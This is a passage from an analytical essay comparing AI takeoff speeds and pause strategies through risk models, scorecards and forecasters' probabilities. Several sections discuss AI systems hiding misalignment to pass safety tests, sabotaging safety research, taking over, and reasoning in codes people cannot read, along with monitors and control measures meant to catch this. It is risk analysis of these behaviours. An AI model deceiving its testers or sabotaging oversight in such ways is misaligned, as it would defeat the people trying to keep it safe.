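A third view holds that the effect of a longer takeoff on risk depends on the capability level at which the extra months come, whereas the first two views treat length as the main consideration. The value of a month is how much one more month of delay at a given level reduces cumulative hazard (H). Researchers can learn more in a month with strong systems than in a month with weak ones, but that month is also more dangerous. A 36-month takeoff could therefore be safer or more dangerous than an 18-month one, depending on when the extra months come.

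### Quickly to AGI, then a pause

Bostrom's working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) builds this view into a model. Phase 1 runs from now until developers could deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term he deliberately leaves imprecise. Phase 2 is a pause in which developers have AGI but choose not to use it at large scale. The pause ends with a launch that either succeeds or causes a catastrophe, so almost all the AI danger in the model is step hazard.

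Safety research removes a percentage of the remaining risk each year, and the percentage depends on the phase:

| Phase | Length | Remaining risk removed per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1: before AGI | 0, 5, 10 or 20 years | 5% or 10% |
| 2a: first months with AGI | 0.3 years | 70% |
| 2b: continued fast progress | 1 year | 25% |
| 2c: slower progress | 5 years | 5% or 10% |
| 2d: fundamental research | unlimited | 2% |

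Progress jumps at the start of the pause because researchers finally have the real system to study and can use it to help with the work. It then slows as they run out of easy problems. Bostrom gives reasons for this order, but the lengths and percentages are assumptions.

To combine the phases, he converts each yearly reduction g into a continuous rate, r = −ln(1 − g). He multiplies each rate by the years spent in that phase and adds these up to get R. If launching today has a risk of p₀, the risk at launch is p₀ × e^(−R). In phase 2a, r is 1.204, so 0.3 years adds 0.36 to R and leaves 70 percent of the risk. Phase 2b leaves 75 percent of that. Together they cut a 50 percent risk to 26 percent in 1.3 years. The next five years, with a reduction of 5 percent a year, cut it only to 20 percent.

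The effect of timing is easiest to see with a fixed launch date. Suppose that launching today would carry a 50 percent risk, that research before AGI removes 5 percent of the remaining risk each year, and that the launch will happen in five years. If developers take all five years to reach AGI and launch immediately, the risk is 39 percent. If they reach AGI after 3.7 years and pause for the remaining 1.3, the launch date is the same but the risk is 22 percent.

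*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives the best length of pause for eight scenarios. In the four where slow phases remove 5 percent of the risk a year, some of the results are:

| AGI available in | 5% initial risk | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 6.3 years |
| 5 years | 3.6 months | 9.4 months | 1.3 years | 2.2 years | 5.0 years |
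| 10 years | 1.2 months | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |
| 20 years | none | 3.6 months | 11.1 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |

Here "initial risk" means the risk of launching today. In the later rows, the risk has already fallen by the time AGI arrives. At an initial risk of 1 percent, launching without a pause is the best choice in all eight scenarios.

Many of the pauses last exactly 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years, which is when phases 2a, 2b and 2c end. The best time to end a pause is therefore often when the assumed rate of progress drops. If the period of fast progress lasted three years instead of 1.3, many of the pauses would probably be longer.

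### Why the pause is short

The pauses in the table are short because people die of ordinary causes during a pause, at 2.5 percent a year, and because later benefits count for less in the model. The model balances the risk of catastrophe against the life expectancy of people alive now, not against the hazard of living with dangerous AI. If preventing catastrophe were all that mattered, launching would never be optimal in the model, since each further year of research removes a little more risk. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* sets aside the question of which timing would minimise existential risk.

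The advice to reach AGI quickly depends even more on ordinary deaths. Suppose that AGI is five years away, the initial risk is 50 percent and research before AGI removes 5 percent of the risk a year. If decision-makers could speed up phase 1, the model's optimal plan would be to skip it entirely, pause for 1.3 years and launch 3.7 years before AGI would otherwise have arrived. The risk at launch would be 26 percent, compared with 20 percent if they let the five years pass and then took the same pause. Hurrying makes catastrophe more likely, but it is still optimal in the model because more people live to see the benefits. At an initial risk of 80 percent, the optimal launch is instead 2.2 years after AGI would otherwise have arrived.

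Someone who wants to minimise catastrophe can therefore accept the late pause and reject the hurry. They would still need a reason to end the pause, which state hazard could provide. Suppose the paused system and others like it add a hazard of 1 percent a month (an invented figure). If the risk is 50 percent when AGI becomes available, the pause would lower total risk for about 11 months. After that, each further month would raise it, because research would remove less hazard in a month than waiting adds.

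Bostrom expects that if death rates change sharply around the arrival of AGI, they are more likely to rise than fall, because AI could spread the ability to make bioweapons or raise the chance of war. Doubling the death rate shortens the five-year pause in the table above to 1.3 years. If medicine made ordinary deaths rare instead, the same pause would grow to 13.6 years.

A late pause also lets people test the system they intend to launch. In an extension of the model, its risk is one of seven levels from 1 to 99 percent, and they don't know which. They run a test each time research has removed another fifth of the risk, and the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. The best policy is to launch sooner after passes and wait longer after failures. When AGI is five years away and the slow phases remove 10 percent of the risk a year, testing lengthens the average pause from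 1.5 to 3 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 15.1 to 11.5 percent. When AGI is available today, testing shortens the pause and slightly raises the risk, because under the best policy an earlier launch is again worth some loss of safety.

These tests are assumed to give accurate results. A system that hid its misalignment might pass every time, and people would then end the pause early, when they most needed it.

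### How a pause can make things worse

Bostrom warns that efforts to pause AI could do more harm than good, and some of his reasons concern timing. If a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse a later one that would help. If a pause lasts too long, it may become a permanent ban, and people would never get the benefits of superintelligence. A pause also prolongs the dangers of existing AI.

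Other harms come from how people carry out a pause. Bad rules could replace safety work with box-ticking. Development could move to less careful countries, secret programmes or the military, especially if the rules exempt national security. Enforcing a worldwide pause might require a control apparatus that outlasts its purpose. He doesn't estimate how likely any of these harms are, so they are risks to check for rather than a case against pausing.

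He considers a pause by the leading developer relatively attractive, because it needs no new regulator and ends on its own when a competitor catches up. But he estimates that current leads are only a few months. A pause that short might cover phase 2a, when research is most productive, but probably not the year of fairly fast progress that follows. A government or an international agreement could make the pause long enough to cover that year, but there would be more risk of it going wrong or never ending.

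### Four ways to pace development

The AI Futures Project also wants the extra time to come late. *How to pace the US frontier* argues that going too quickly is most dangerous late in the takeoff, and that time is also most valuable then, because smarter AI can help with alignment and governance. Its four proposals would add time at different stages:

| Option | Example of the rule | When most of the extra time comes |
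|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | All compute must serve external customers | At the capability level reached when the rule begins |
| Compute minimums | At least 70% of compute for external customers and 25% for published safety research | At fairly low capability |
| Limit on AI used for AI research | Only models that finished training at least nine months ago may help | Later than with compute minimums |
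| Risk limit | Each company must stay below 1% existential risk a month | Whenever assessors judge the risk to be highest |

The group does not explain why a constant cut in research compute gains most of its time early. A possible reason is that the early stages of a takeoff would probably take longest at full speed, because AI is not yet doing much to speed up the research. Suppose that three successive stages would take 10, 5 and 3 months at full speed. A rule that makes research half as fast throughout adds 10, 5 and 3 months, so more than half of the extra time comes in the first stage. The last and most dangerous stage still takes only six months. A regulator could instead add all 18 extra months to the last stage, which would then take 21 months.

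Another option is to require that models used for AI research be at least a certain age, such as nine months. This would barely hold developers back when progress is slow, because a nine-month-old model would be nearly as useful as a new one. It would have the most effect in a fast takeoff, when the older model would be far behind. It would also delay the point at which AI could sabotage research or align the next model to itself. Auditors would have to decide which uses of a model count as AI research. The AI Futures Project still thinks a good risk limit would add the extra time at a better point.

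Under a risk limit, independent assessors would estimate the danger from each company's operations over a coming period. Companies could move quickly when they had strong evidence of safety, and would have to slow down or withdraw a model when they didn't. In the group's worked example, the limit cuts the risk of catastrophe from 75 percent in a full-speed takeoff to about 40 percent, an H of 0.51.

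The group says this would mean about 1 percent a month for each of three companies. At that rate, the three companies together would use up an H of 0.51 in 17 months, roughly the length of the full-speed takeoff. If the rule made the takeoff much longer, the average risk per month would have to fall further to keep the total at 40 percent.

The group calls a well-run risk limit ideal but sees several ways it could fail. Companies would press assessors to call their models safe, and a hostile government could use subjective judgments to punish a company it disliked. A company could also keep this month's risk low without doing the long-term research it will need later. Compute minimums are cruder but easier to check, and they may be better if security is poor, because holding American models at a lower level gives rivals less to steal or copy.

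### How late is too late

Members of the AI Futures Project agree that aggressive pacing should start at roughly the Automated Coder milestone, but they disagree about whether it should start today. Some think starting today would clearly help, while others think it would make little difference or help slightly. Starting now would delay the Automated Coder but lengthen the takeoff less than waiting would.

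Several of their reasons for acting early are about making a later slowdown possible. Regulators would gain experience, and a moderate rule now would set a precedent for a stricter one later. A government that planned to wait for the Automated Coder might change its mind, or might not recognise the milestone until developers had passed a more dangerous one. An extra month early on could therefore be worth having even if researchers learned little during it.

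Waiting until AGI to pause, as in Bostrom's model, is even riskier. He assumes researchers can study the AGI safely as long as nobody deploys it widely. The AI Futures Project worries about what AI might do inside the company before it is widely deployed. If the AI can already sabotage safety research, nobody may be able to trust the work done during the most productive part of the pause.

The best time to slow down would then be when AI is capable enough to help but not yet capable enough to defeat the people checking it. On this view, the length of that period matters more than the total length of the takeoff. Nobody knows whether that period would be long or very short.

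### The overhang objection

A pause could also lose the time it is meant to gain, if developers build up a compute overhang and then use it. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* discusses whether progress after a pause resumes at its old rate or catches up to where it would have been. If it catches up completely, the pause has only moved time from higher capability levels to lower ones, which makes things worse if time at higher levels is more valuable.

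This is a serious problem for *AI 2040: Plan A*, the AI Futures Project's July 2026 scenario. In the plan, the American and Chinese governments take joint control of new chips and locate all existing ones. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains that every chip then goes to a data centre that both sides can audit, so the agreement doesn't depend on trust. According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, training later resumes, and frontier companies must publish their algorithms and provide access to their models.

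The plan puts much of its extra time late. Rodriguez and Cox report that development would pause in the mid-2030s, at top-expert-dominating AI. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes what researchers would do during the pause. They would first build control systems in which separately trained AIs monitor one another, then use interpretability and better training to make expert-level AIs that are honest and cooperative. Large numbers of those AIs would do alignment research and try to develop systems whose safety people could understand or prove. If they failed, the pause could continue indefinitely.

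The problem is that the deal holds back software while compute keeps growing. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* calculates the effect of the deal breaking down. Under the plan, the world has about 100 times as much compute by 2033 as in 2030, and about another 100 times by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion (rapid progress in which AI improves AI) about five times as fast. A collapse in 2033 would therefore make it about 25 times as fast, so progress that would have taken a year would take about two weeks. A collapse in 2040 would make it about 600 times as fast, and the same progress would take less than a day. Both results depend on the fivefold estimate, which is a judgment that nobody has tested at anything like this scale.

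A short pause would build up much less overhang. At the compute growth the plan assumes for its first three years, 3.6 months of unused growth would make a later climb about 1.4 times as fast, and 1.3 years would make it about 4.3 times as fast. So the overhang objection is much stronger against a decade of delay than against the pauses Bostrom recommends.

Algorithms accumulate along with compute. Companies could publish new ones that the treaty authorities considered too dangerous to use, and a country that broke the deal could use them all at once. More countries and companies would also have enough compute to attempt an intelligence explosion, and each might be tempted to go first for fear that another would.

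How much this matters depends on the danger without a deal. If a full-speed takeoff is 99 percent likely to kill everyone, a faster one can't raise the risk much. But if the risk is 10 percent because limited compute would have prevented an intelligence explosion, the plan could create a new danger.

### Destroying the compute

The AI Futures Project's answer is "mutually assured compute destruction". As Forethought describes it, the United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and its chips would run only while they received encrypted permission from China. China's data centres would be in Canada, under the same arrangement with the United States. If either country broke the deal, the other would withhold permission and destroy the data centres.

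Forethought doubts that this would be fast enough. If detecting a violation took several days, the intelligence explosion might already be over, or the cheating country might have copied its new models and algorithms to a safe place. It could also have disabled the shutdown mechanism or sent troops to defend the data centres.

Its biggest concern is that the other country would choose not to act. The fear of retaliation that stops countries from attacking under nuclear deterrence would here stop a country from enforcing the deal, because if it destroyed its rival's data centres, it would probably lose its own. To prevent rapid rebuilding, the two countries would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then might make up most of the physical economy. A president who was unsure about the danger of AI might hesitate for a few days, which could be long enough for the explosion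 to finish.

Forethought's alternative is to freeze the growth of compute and let software improve slowly. That would leave much less unused compute if the deal collapsed, but it would probably make AI harder to understand. Developers with plenty of compute can run very large models that reason in readable text. If compute is limited, they may need smaller models that reason in internal codes people can't read. Secret projects can also obtain leaked software improvements more easily than data centres.

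One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement expects researchers to discover an algorithm so efficient that it could make AI superhuman on modest hardware, and fears that openly published research would give it to everyone. Another thinks this is less likely, because about 90 percent of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of compute. If the first commenter is right, controlling data centres would not be enough to keep the late part of the takeoff slow.

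Forethought is unsure which approach is safer but leans towards starting with software, because that choice is easier to reverse. If researchers find that they can't align the new systems, governments can allow more chips. If governments start by building chips and then find that they can't enforce the deal, they would have to persuade people to destroy data centres and factories that had become hugely valuable.

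## Scorecards and judged probabilities

Proponents of the three views agree on most of the effects of a longer takeoff and disagree mainly about their size. The simplest way to combine the effects is a scorecard, in which someone lists the considerations, marks each as favouring slow or fast takeoff, decides how much each matters, and draws an overall conclusion. Some forecasters skip the list and estimate the probability of catastrophe for each path directly, but both methods rely on judgment throughout.

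### Push for slow, prepare for fast

Cotton-Barratt and Ord base their comparison on three considerations. First, safety work today is near-sighted, because researchers don't know what form advanced AI will take and may study the wrong problem. In a slow takeoff, researchers could see what they were dealing with, which could make their work several times more valuable. Second, a slow takeoff would let concern spread through society, perhaps until AI safety had as much support as work on climate change, or more. Cotton-Barratt and Ord therefore estimate that there would be hundreds of times as much safety work. Third, they think several developers would probably hold comparable power, which they see as having advantages but not as clearly good.

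Two entries therefore favour a slow takeoff, one is uncertain, and none favours a fast one. Cotton-Barratt and Ord conclude that people should generally push for a slow takeoff when they can influence the speed. But their list leaves out the hazard of living longer with dangerous systems. Adding it might not change their conclusion, since hundreds of times as much safety work could remove a lot of hazard.

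They advise safety researchers to concentrate on fast takeoffs, where today's research may be most of what anyone has. In a slow takeoff, many more people will work on the problem later, so today's research will be a tiny part of the total.

The size of this effect depends on how safety improves with research. Suppose each doubling of the total work raises the chance of a good outcome by the same amount. The value of one more year of research is then inversely proportional to the work already done. If researchers would do 100 times as much work in a slow takeoff as in a fast one, an extra year of research is worth 100 times as much in the fast case. Preparing for a slow takeoff instead would make sense only if a researcher thought it more than 100 times as likely as a fast one.

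A reader of Cotton-Barratt and Ord's essay asked whether its advice depends on how hard alignment is. If a fast takeoff is almost hopeless, a little more research won't change the outcome, and researchers might do better to prepare for a slow takeoff that they have a real chance of getting through. Someone replied that this was a valid point but called for only a modest adjustment. They argued that none of the arguments about the difficulty of alignment is very robust, so researchers should allow for a wide range of difficulties, including some where a small amount of extra work would be enough.

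The two pieces of advice can conflict when a choice affects both how dangerous a fast takeoff would be and how likely it is. Cotton-Barratt and Ord give the example of neuromorphic AI, which imitates the brain. It would probably be harder to understand and control than AI with a clearer internal structure, which is a serious drawback in a fast takeoff. But its opacity might also make it worse at improving itself, so a fast takeoff would be less likely. Some invented figures show how this could work out:

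| | Clearer structure | Neuromorphic |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that takeoff is fast | 50% | 20% |
| Chance of catastrophe if fast | 60% | 70% |
| Chance of catastrophe if slow | 20% | 25% |
| Overall chance of catastrophe | 40% | 34% |

In this example, neuromorphic AI is more dangerous than the other design at either takeoff speed, but safer overall because it makes the more dangerous speed less likely. Anyone who scored the two designs separately for each speed would choose the wrong one both times. Cotton-Barratt and Ord therefore think technical researchers can reasonably assume a fast takeoff, but people choosing a strategy can't, because their choices may change the speed.

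### Arguing from precedent

The EA Forum essay that compares a fast takeoff to the first nuclear test has a longer list, with entries on both sides. Its author doesn't set them out as a scorecard, but most of them fit into one:

| Consideration | Favours |
|---|---|
| Researchers can experiment on weaker systems first | Slow |
| Engineers can reason more easily about small changes | Slow |
| Outsiders have time to notice an unsafe project and stop it | Slow |
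| No single step looks big enough to justify a full check | Fast |
| People get used to AI and dismiss warnings | Fast |
| Mass unemployment and unrest overtake today's policy work | Fast |
| More projects start, and the AIs already in use may not stop a dangerous one | Fast |

Four of the seven entries favour a fast takeoff, yet the author thinks a slow one is more likely to end well. The other three must therefore carry more weight, but the author doesn't say how much. The count means little because the first two entries are close enough to merge, and someone else could list unemployment and unrest separately.

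Some entries could also move to the other side of the scorecard. People might come to treat AI like nuclear power, which everyone agrees needs extensive safety measures. The author finds it more plausible that years without a catastrophe would make warnings look alarmist, and admits that this reaction would be somewhat reasonable, since each uneventful year is some evidence of safety.

The value of practising on weaker systems also depends on people's attitudes. The author looks for a trap when a much stronger chess player seems to blunder, but never checks a calculator by hand and so wouldn't notice if it occasionally gave subtly wrong answers. If people think of AI as they do a calculator, they will learn less from a slow takeoff than the scorecard suggests.

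The author uses history to judge how people would respond to a danger. Scientists judged that the nuclear test was unlikely to cause the feared disaster and that the fears about CERN's collider were baseless, and both projects went ahead. These cases show that scientists took the fears seriously, but not that they would have stopped if their findings had been less reassuring. The historical record also has a selection effect, because if a test had ignited the atmosphere, nobody would have survived to write about it.

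The technologies that people have given up are not much more help. In most of the author's examples, the harm was already visible or people lost no great advantage by stopping. A reader suggested human cloning and genetic engineering, where people held back before any disaster. But the reader thought their reasons were almost entirely ethical, so it isn't clear that fear of an accident would have had the same effect.

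The author also rejects the advice to concentrate on fast takeoffs. Gaining much from a slow one would take luck or competent institutions, and someone has to prepare those institutions. Cotton-Barratt and Ord assume that many people will do useful safety work once the danger is close. If they are wrong, early work on slow takeoffs is worth more than they suggest.

### Comparing whole scenarios

Another approach is to compare complete stories of how things go wrong. In *Distinguishing AI takeover scenarios*, Clarke and Martin (2021) sort seven published stories by speed, by whether one AI or many take over, and by the AIs' goals. Two of the stories are fast and five are slow, where "slow" means that capability rises without a sudden jump.

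Takeoff speed alone doesn't determine how many AIs compete. In one of the stories, capability jumps within months, but the key breakthrough spreads quickly and many AI systems divide up the economy. In another, progress is gradual, but one project buys more hardware, pulls ahead and ends up with the only AI that matters. Scorecards often treat having many competing AIs as a feature of slow takeoff, which would be wrong in both stories.

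A follow-up to that comparison examines what each scenario assumes. In a fast takeoff, the AI becomes too powerful before anyone can respond, so a single decision to build it may be enough to cause a catastrophe. In a slow takeoff, people must keep using dangerous systems for years, which usually requires strong commercial or political pressure. But a less capable AI could then take over, because people have already put it in charge of factories and other equipment.

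An entry's importance can therefore depend on takeoff speed. For example, whether developers can correct misaligned systems with quick fixes matters a great deal in most of the slow stories, but not at all in the classic fast story, because nobody has time to apply a fix.

Scorecard entries can also conflict. Quick fixes that prevent small accidents remove the warnings those accidents would have given. A scorecard that lists both the fixes and the warnings as benefits of a slow takeoff may be counting benefits that can't occur together.

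Clarke and Martin also cite a survey in which AI safety and governance researchers assumed that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and estimated how likely different scenarios were to have been the cause. On average, they gave 16 percent to a sudden takeover by one superintelligent AI and 34 percent to two of the slow stories combined. War and misuse together got 26 percent, and other causes got most of the rest.

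The survey starts from a catastrophe and asks which kind it was, but someone choosing a takeoff speed needs to know how likely a catastrophe is at each speed. To compare the speeds, we have to divide each one's share of the catastrophe probability by how likely that speed was in the first place. If the researchers thought slow and fast takeoffs equally likely, their answers for these three stories would make a slow takeoff 2.1 times as dangerous as a fast one. If they thought a slow takeoff three times as likely, the same answers would make it about 30 percent less dangerous.

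### A scorecard that changes its mind

In the following scorecard, which is invented, each consideration has a weight from 1 to 5:

| Consideration | Favours | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| More time for safety research | Slow | 5 |
| Practice on weaker systems | Slow | 3 |
| More time for governments to respond | Slow | 2 |
| Longer exposure to dangerous systems | Fast | 5 |
| More developers at the frontier | Fast | 4 |

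Slow takeoff wins by 10 points to 9. Someone might object that practice on weaker systems is mostly a kind of safety research, which is already on the list, and cut the weight of practice from 3 to 1. Fast takeoff would then win by 9 to 8, without any new evidence about AI.

Double counting of this kind is hard to avoid because a cause and its effect can look like separate considerations. It can happen on the other side of the scorecard too. More developers could mean more competition, which could mean less spending on safety, so a critic of slow takeoff could easily list one worry as three entries.

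Adding the weights also leaves out effects that multiply. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each developer contributes a hazard of 1 percent a month during a 36-month takeoff. A fourth developer then adds 0.36 to the cumulative hazard, H. If safety research has removed 90 percent of the hazard, the same developer adds only 0.036. The right weight for "more developers" therefore depends on how well the research goes.

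Finally, the points have no unit. By giving research and exposure 5 points each, the scorer claims that they cancel out, but doesn't say how much research or how many months of exposure. A takeoff of three years and one of thirty would get the same score. The scorer could fix this by stating each entry as a change in H. For example, "practice: 3 points" might become "practice removes 0.3 from H", and critics could then ask for evidence. Doing this for every entry, and allowing for the effects that multiply, would turn the scorecard into a model.

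### Putting a probability on each path

Forecasters who estimate a probability of catastrophe for each path avoid the problem of units. In the AI Futures Project's worked example, a risk limit cuts the chance of irreversible AI takeover from 75 percent to about 40 percent while the United States stays ahead of China.

These figures are judgments. The group offers them "for the sake of example" and says it is highly uncertain about both takeoff speed and the difficulty of alignment. Gan fits a model to the 75 percent figure, so the model's results aren't independent evidence for that figure.

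The group compares its example with the US safety limit for aircraft, which allows a one in a billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. It suggests an average risk of 1 percent a month for each company, which is about one in 73,000 per hour, or nearly 14,000 times the aviation limit. Aviation regulators can also draw on a long record of flights and accidents, and no such record exists for AI takeover.

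The 75 percent is also hard to interpret exactly, because an AI takeover would probably happen in many steps. The AI Futures Project considers early thresholds, such as the point when a company's chief executive can no longer turn off its data centre, and late ones, such as a billion deaths. Forecasters who otherwise agree could give different probabilities because they have different thresholds in mind.

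The group has also compared the plans it discusses in *AI 2040*. Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*, a guide for business readers, reports estimates by Eli Lifland, one of the scenario's authors. They assume that the United States attempts each plan from early 2029. Lifland gives the chance of avoiding a misaligned takeover, so the table subtracts this from 100 percent to get the risk, and adds the corresponding H:

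| Plan | Takeoff | Risk of takeover | H |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified international slowdown | 6 years | 28% | 0.33 |
| B: sabotage China and spend the lead on safety | 2–3 years | 50% | 0.69 |
| C+: slow down through American regulation | 1.5 years | 55% | 0.80 |
| C: leading company spends some of its lead on safety | 1.1 years | 60% | 0.92 |
| D: race at nearly full speed | 1 year | 75% | 1.39 |

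Lifland is "very much not confident" in the precise figures, but he is confident that Plan A is substantially better than Plans B to D. He measures takeoff from the Automated Coder to AI capable of taking over, while the 18 months in the worked example end at top-expert-dominating AI, so the lengths are not directly comparable.

The 40 percent in the worked example is well below Lifland's 55 percent for American regulation. The two figures don't necessarily conflict, because his is a median over better and worse ways of carrying out the plan, while the example describes what one kind of regulation could achieve. But the difference is large, since H is 0.88 lower than under racing in the example and only 0.59 lower in Lifland's estimate for Plan C+.

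Members of the group also differ about Plan A. Kokotajlo's 15 percent chance of total catastrophe under the plan corresponds to an H of 0.16, half of Lifland's. They may disagree about how dangerous the plan is, or they may be counting different outcomes, since people could survive a takeover. For a race, Kokotajlo says in *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* only that loss of control is more likely than not, which is consistent with Lifland's 75 percent and with any other figure above 50 percent.

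### Plans that differ in more than speed

In Lifland's estimates, plans with longer takeoffs have lower risks. The plans also differ in other ways, so the estimates alone don't show that the extra time makes them safer.

Plan C lasts only about five weeks longer than Plan D, yet its H is 0.47 lower, a reduction of about 0.39 for each extra month. Plan A lasts almost five years longer than Plan C, but the reduction is only about 0.01 a month. If length were all that mattered, each of the first five extra weeks would lower H about 40 times as much as each later week. Rounding could explain some of this, because the takeoff lengths are approximate. More likely, Lifland expects the leading company to put much more effort into safety in Plan C than in Plan D, which only requires the company to spend at least 1 percent of its resources on safety.

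Plan A also involves much more than delay, including published research and shared audits of data centres. Someone who imposed a six-year takeoff without any of this shouldn't expect the risk to fall to 28 percent.

The people carrying out the plans may differ too. The American and Chinese governments are most likely to agree to Plan A if both have seen convincing evidence of danger and trust each other enough to negotiate. If Lifland assumed these conditions, some of the low risk comes from them, and a president who tried the plan without them would probably achieve less. His estimates would then partly compare worlds where takeoff is slow with worlds where it is fast, but the president needs to know what slowing down would do in the actual world.

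This matters because the plan may well be attempted in poor conditions, if at all. Hamamoto reports that five of the scenario's authors, including Lifland, Kokotajlo and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, put the chance of Plan A at 3 to 15 percent and the chance of Plan D at 25 to 50 percent. On Lifland's figures, moving 10 percentage points of probability from Plan D to Plan A would lower the overall risk of takeover by 4.7 points. The reduction would be smaller if the added cases of Plan A were mostly reluctant or poorly run.

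The ranking also depends on which outcome is measured. On takeover risk alone, sabotaging China (Plan B) looks slightly safer than regulating American companies. But according to the scenario, Plan B carries a high risk of war, which this measure doesn't include, and Lifland gives both plans the same 25 percent chance of a great future.

### Where a list is enough

The EA Forum essay's author expected readers to use it mostly as a list of considerations, without drawing a conclusion from it. A list makes omissions easy to see. Anyone who reads Cotton-Barratt and Ord's three considerations can see that exposure is missing. If a forecaster says "75 percent", readers can't tell whether the forecaster left out exposure or counted it twice.

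A list can also show people where they disagree. Two people might score every entry alike except for how governments would respond to a warning. They could then look at how governments have responded to warnings so far, instead of arguing about takeoff speed in general. If they had started with only their overall risk estimates, say 30 percent and 60 percent, they wouldn't know which assumption they disagreed about.

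Sometimes a list is enough to compare two options without weights. Suppose two rules would each add a year at the same capability level, with the same developers and the same enforcement, but one also gives outside researchers access to the models. If the access does no harm on any of the other entries, that rule is better whatever the weights. Comparing a slow takeoff with a fast one is harder because the extra months give researchers more time but also add exposure, and someone has to estimate how much of each a month brings.

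## A model of research time against exposure

Gan's takeoff model measures research time and exposure in the same unit, cumulative hazard, H. It covers one developer's progress from the Automated Coder to top-expert-dominating AI and calculates how H changes if the developer slows down. Its inputs are judgments and assumptions, so the numbers below describe a scenario and don't estimate the actual risk.

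### Compute and capability

Time, t, is the number of months since the Automated Coder. The developer's compute, K, doubles every six months regardless of anyone's decisions, so it grows eightfold over an 18-month takeoff. The developer divides this compute among capability research (a share x), safety research (s) and customers (i). At full speed, x is 50 percent, s is 5 percent and i is 45 percent.

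Capability, F, is an index that starts at 0 with the Automated Coder and reaches 1 with top-expert-dominating AI. It rises at the rate

dF/dt = φ(F) × (xK)^ε

The product xK is the compute used for capability research. The exponent ε measures how strongly research speed responds to that compute. Gan sets ε to 1/2, so four times the compute makes research twice as fast. The function φ(F) measures how much progress the same compute produces when AI of capability F helps with the research. It rises tenfold over the takeoff because stronger models help more.

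Growing compute and better AI assistance together make research 28 times as fast at the end of a full-speed takeoff as at the start. The developer needs about 15 months to reach F = 0.5 and three more to reach F = 1.

Under the same equation, any cut in the research share lengthens the takeoff less than proportionally. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, which uses the same model, finds that if the developer halves its research share to 25 percent, the takeoff lasts 22.1 months, less than twice its original length. Halving the share slows research by only about 30 percent, and the slower developer has more compute by the time it reaches each later level.

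### Safety knowledge and the hazard rate

Safety knowledge, S, starts at zero and grows at the rate

dS/dt = σ × y(s)

The safety yield, σ, is the knowledge that a month of research adds when safety gets its usual 5 percent of compute. The multiplier y(s) adjusts this for other shares. It equals 1 at the usual share, 2.16 if safety gets 55 percent of compute, and 2.74 if safety gets all of it. If safety gets no compute, the multiplier is 0.5, because Gan assumes that half of the usual learning comes from work such as studying models already in use.

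Nobody can count units of safety knowledge directly, so the model measures it by what it does to the hazard rate, λ:

λ = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S)

Here h(F) is the state hazard per month of a system with capability F, before any safety knowledge. The step hazard, k(F), is the danger per unit of capability gained, so multiplying it by dF/dt gives the danger per month. For example, if k is 0.3 and the developer climbs a tenth of the capability scale in one month, the step hazard contributes 0.03 that month. If the same climb is spread evenly over two months, it contributes 0.015 in each.

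The last factor, e^(−S), is the protection. Each 0.69 added to S halves the hazard rate. The yield in the scenario is 0.086 a month, so a month of research at the usual share removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard. Knowledge reduces state and step hazard equally, and in the basic version it never becomes outdated.

At full speed, Gan's formulas give the following path:

| Month | Compute (start = 1) | Capability F | Safety knowledge S | Hazard rate per month |
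|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.005 |
| 6 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.52 | 0.010 |
| 12 | 4 | 0.29 | 1.03 | 0.035 |
| 15 | 5.7 | 0.49 | 1.29 | 0.10 |
| 18 | 8 | 1 | 1.55 | 1.20 |

The hazard rate grows about 250-fold even though safety knowledge is growing too. This pattern comes from Gan's assumptions, which set h and k so that the whole takeoff has a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, state hazard is half of the total hazard at every date, and three quarters of the total hazard falls in the upper half of the capability scale. Since the developer covers that half in three months, most of the danger comes at the end. Anyone who thinks the first Automated Coder is already very dangerous would expect different results from those below.

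### Slowing down without learning

Suppose first that safety research achieves nothing, so S stays at zero and e^(−S) stays at 1. The developer climbs a small piece of the capability scale, dF, at speed dF/dt, so the climb takes dF ÷ (dF/dt) months. Multiplying the hazard rate by that time gives the hazard of the climb:

h(F) × (months spent on the climb) + k(F) × dF

Speed cancels out of the second term, so the total step hazard from F = 0 to F = 1 is the same whether takeoff lasts one year or ten. The first term grows with every extra month, so H must rise if a developer goes more slowly at every level and nobody learns anything.

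Gan calculates the increase under the compute minimums that the AI Futures Project proposes. He sets capability research at 7.7 percent of compute, which stretches the takeoff from 18 to 30 months. If safety research does nothing, the chance of catastrophe rises from 75 to about 80 percent. H rises by 0.24, all of it from state hazard. The takeoff becomes 67 percent longer, but state hazard grows by only about 35 percent because much of the extra time comes early, when systems are weakest.

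If safety research does nothing, time added late raises the chance of catastrophe much more. For example, a rule that allows only older models to help with AI research raises it by 16.8 percentage points if the rule adds a year, mostly near the end.

An early pause is an exception. A developer that stops for 12 months at the Automated Coder has four times as much compute when it resumes. If it returns to its usual research share, it gets through every later level faster than it would have without the pause, and the takeoff ends only 5.2 months late. The pause adds 0.028 to H, but the faster progress afterward removes 0.201. Even with no learning, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to about 70 percent.

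The benefit comes from spending less time with the most dangerous systems. It turns negative if the pause starts after month 12.8. Gan warns that the benefit also depends on step hazard being proportional to speed. If rushing through the last levels makes each step more dangerous, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider possible, the catch-up could add risk.

### A test for a short pause

Now suppose that safety research works. The developer stops capability research briefly and then continues as it would have done, so it reaches every later capability level with a delay equal to the length of the pause. The pause has two effects on H.

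While the developer waits, F doesn't change, so there is no step hazard. The existing system still poses its state hazard, reduced by what people have learned so far. This reduced rate is w = h(F) × e^(−S), and waiting a month adds about w to H.

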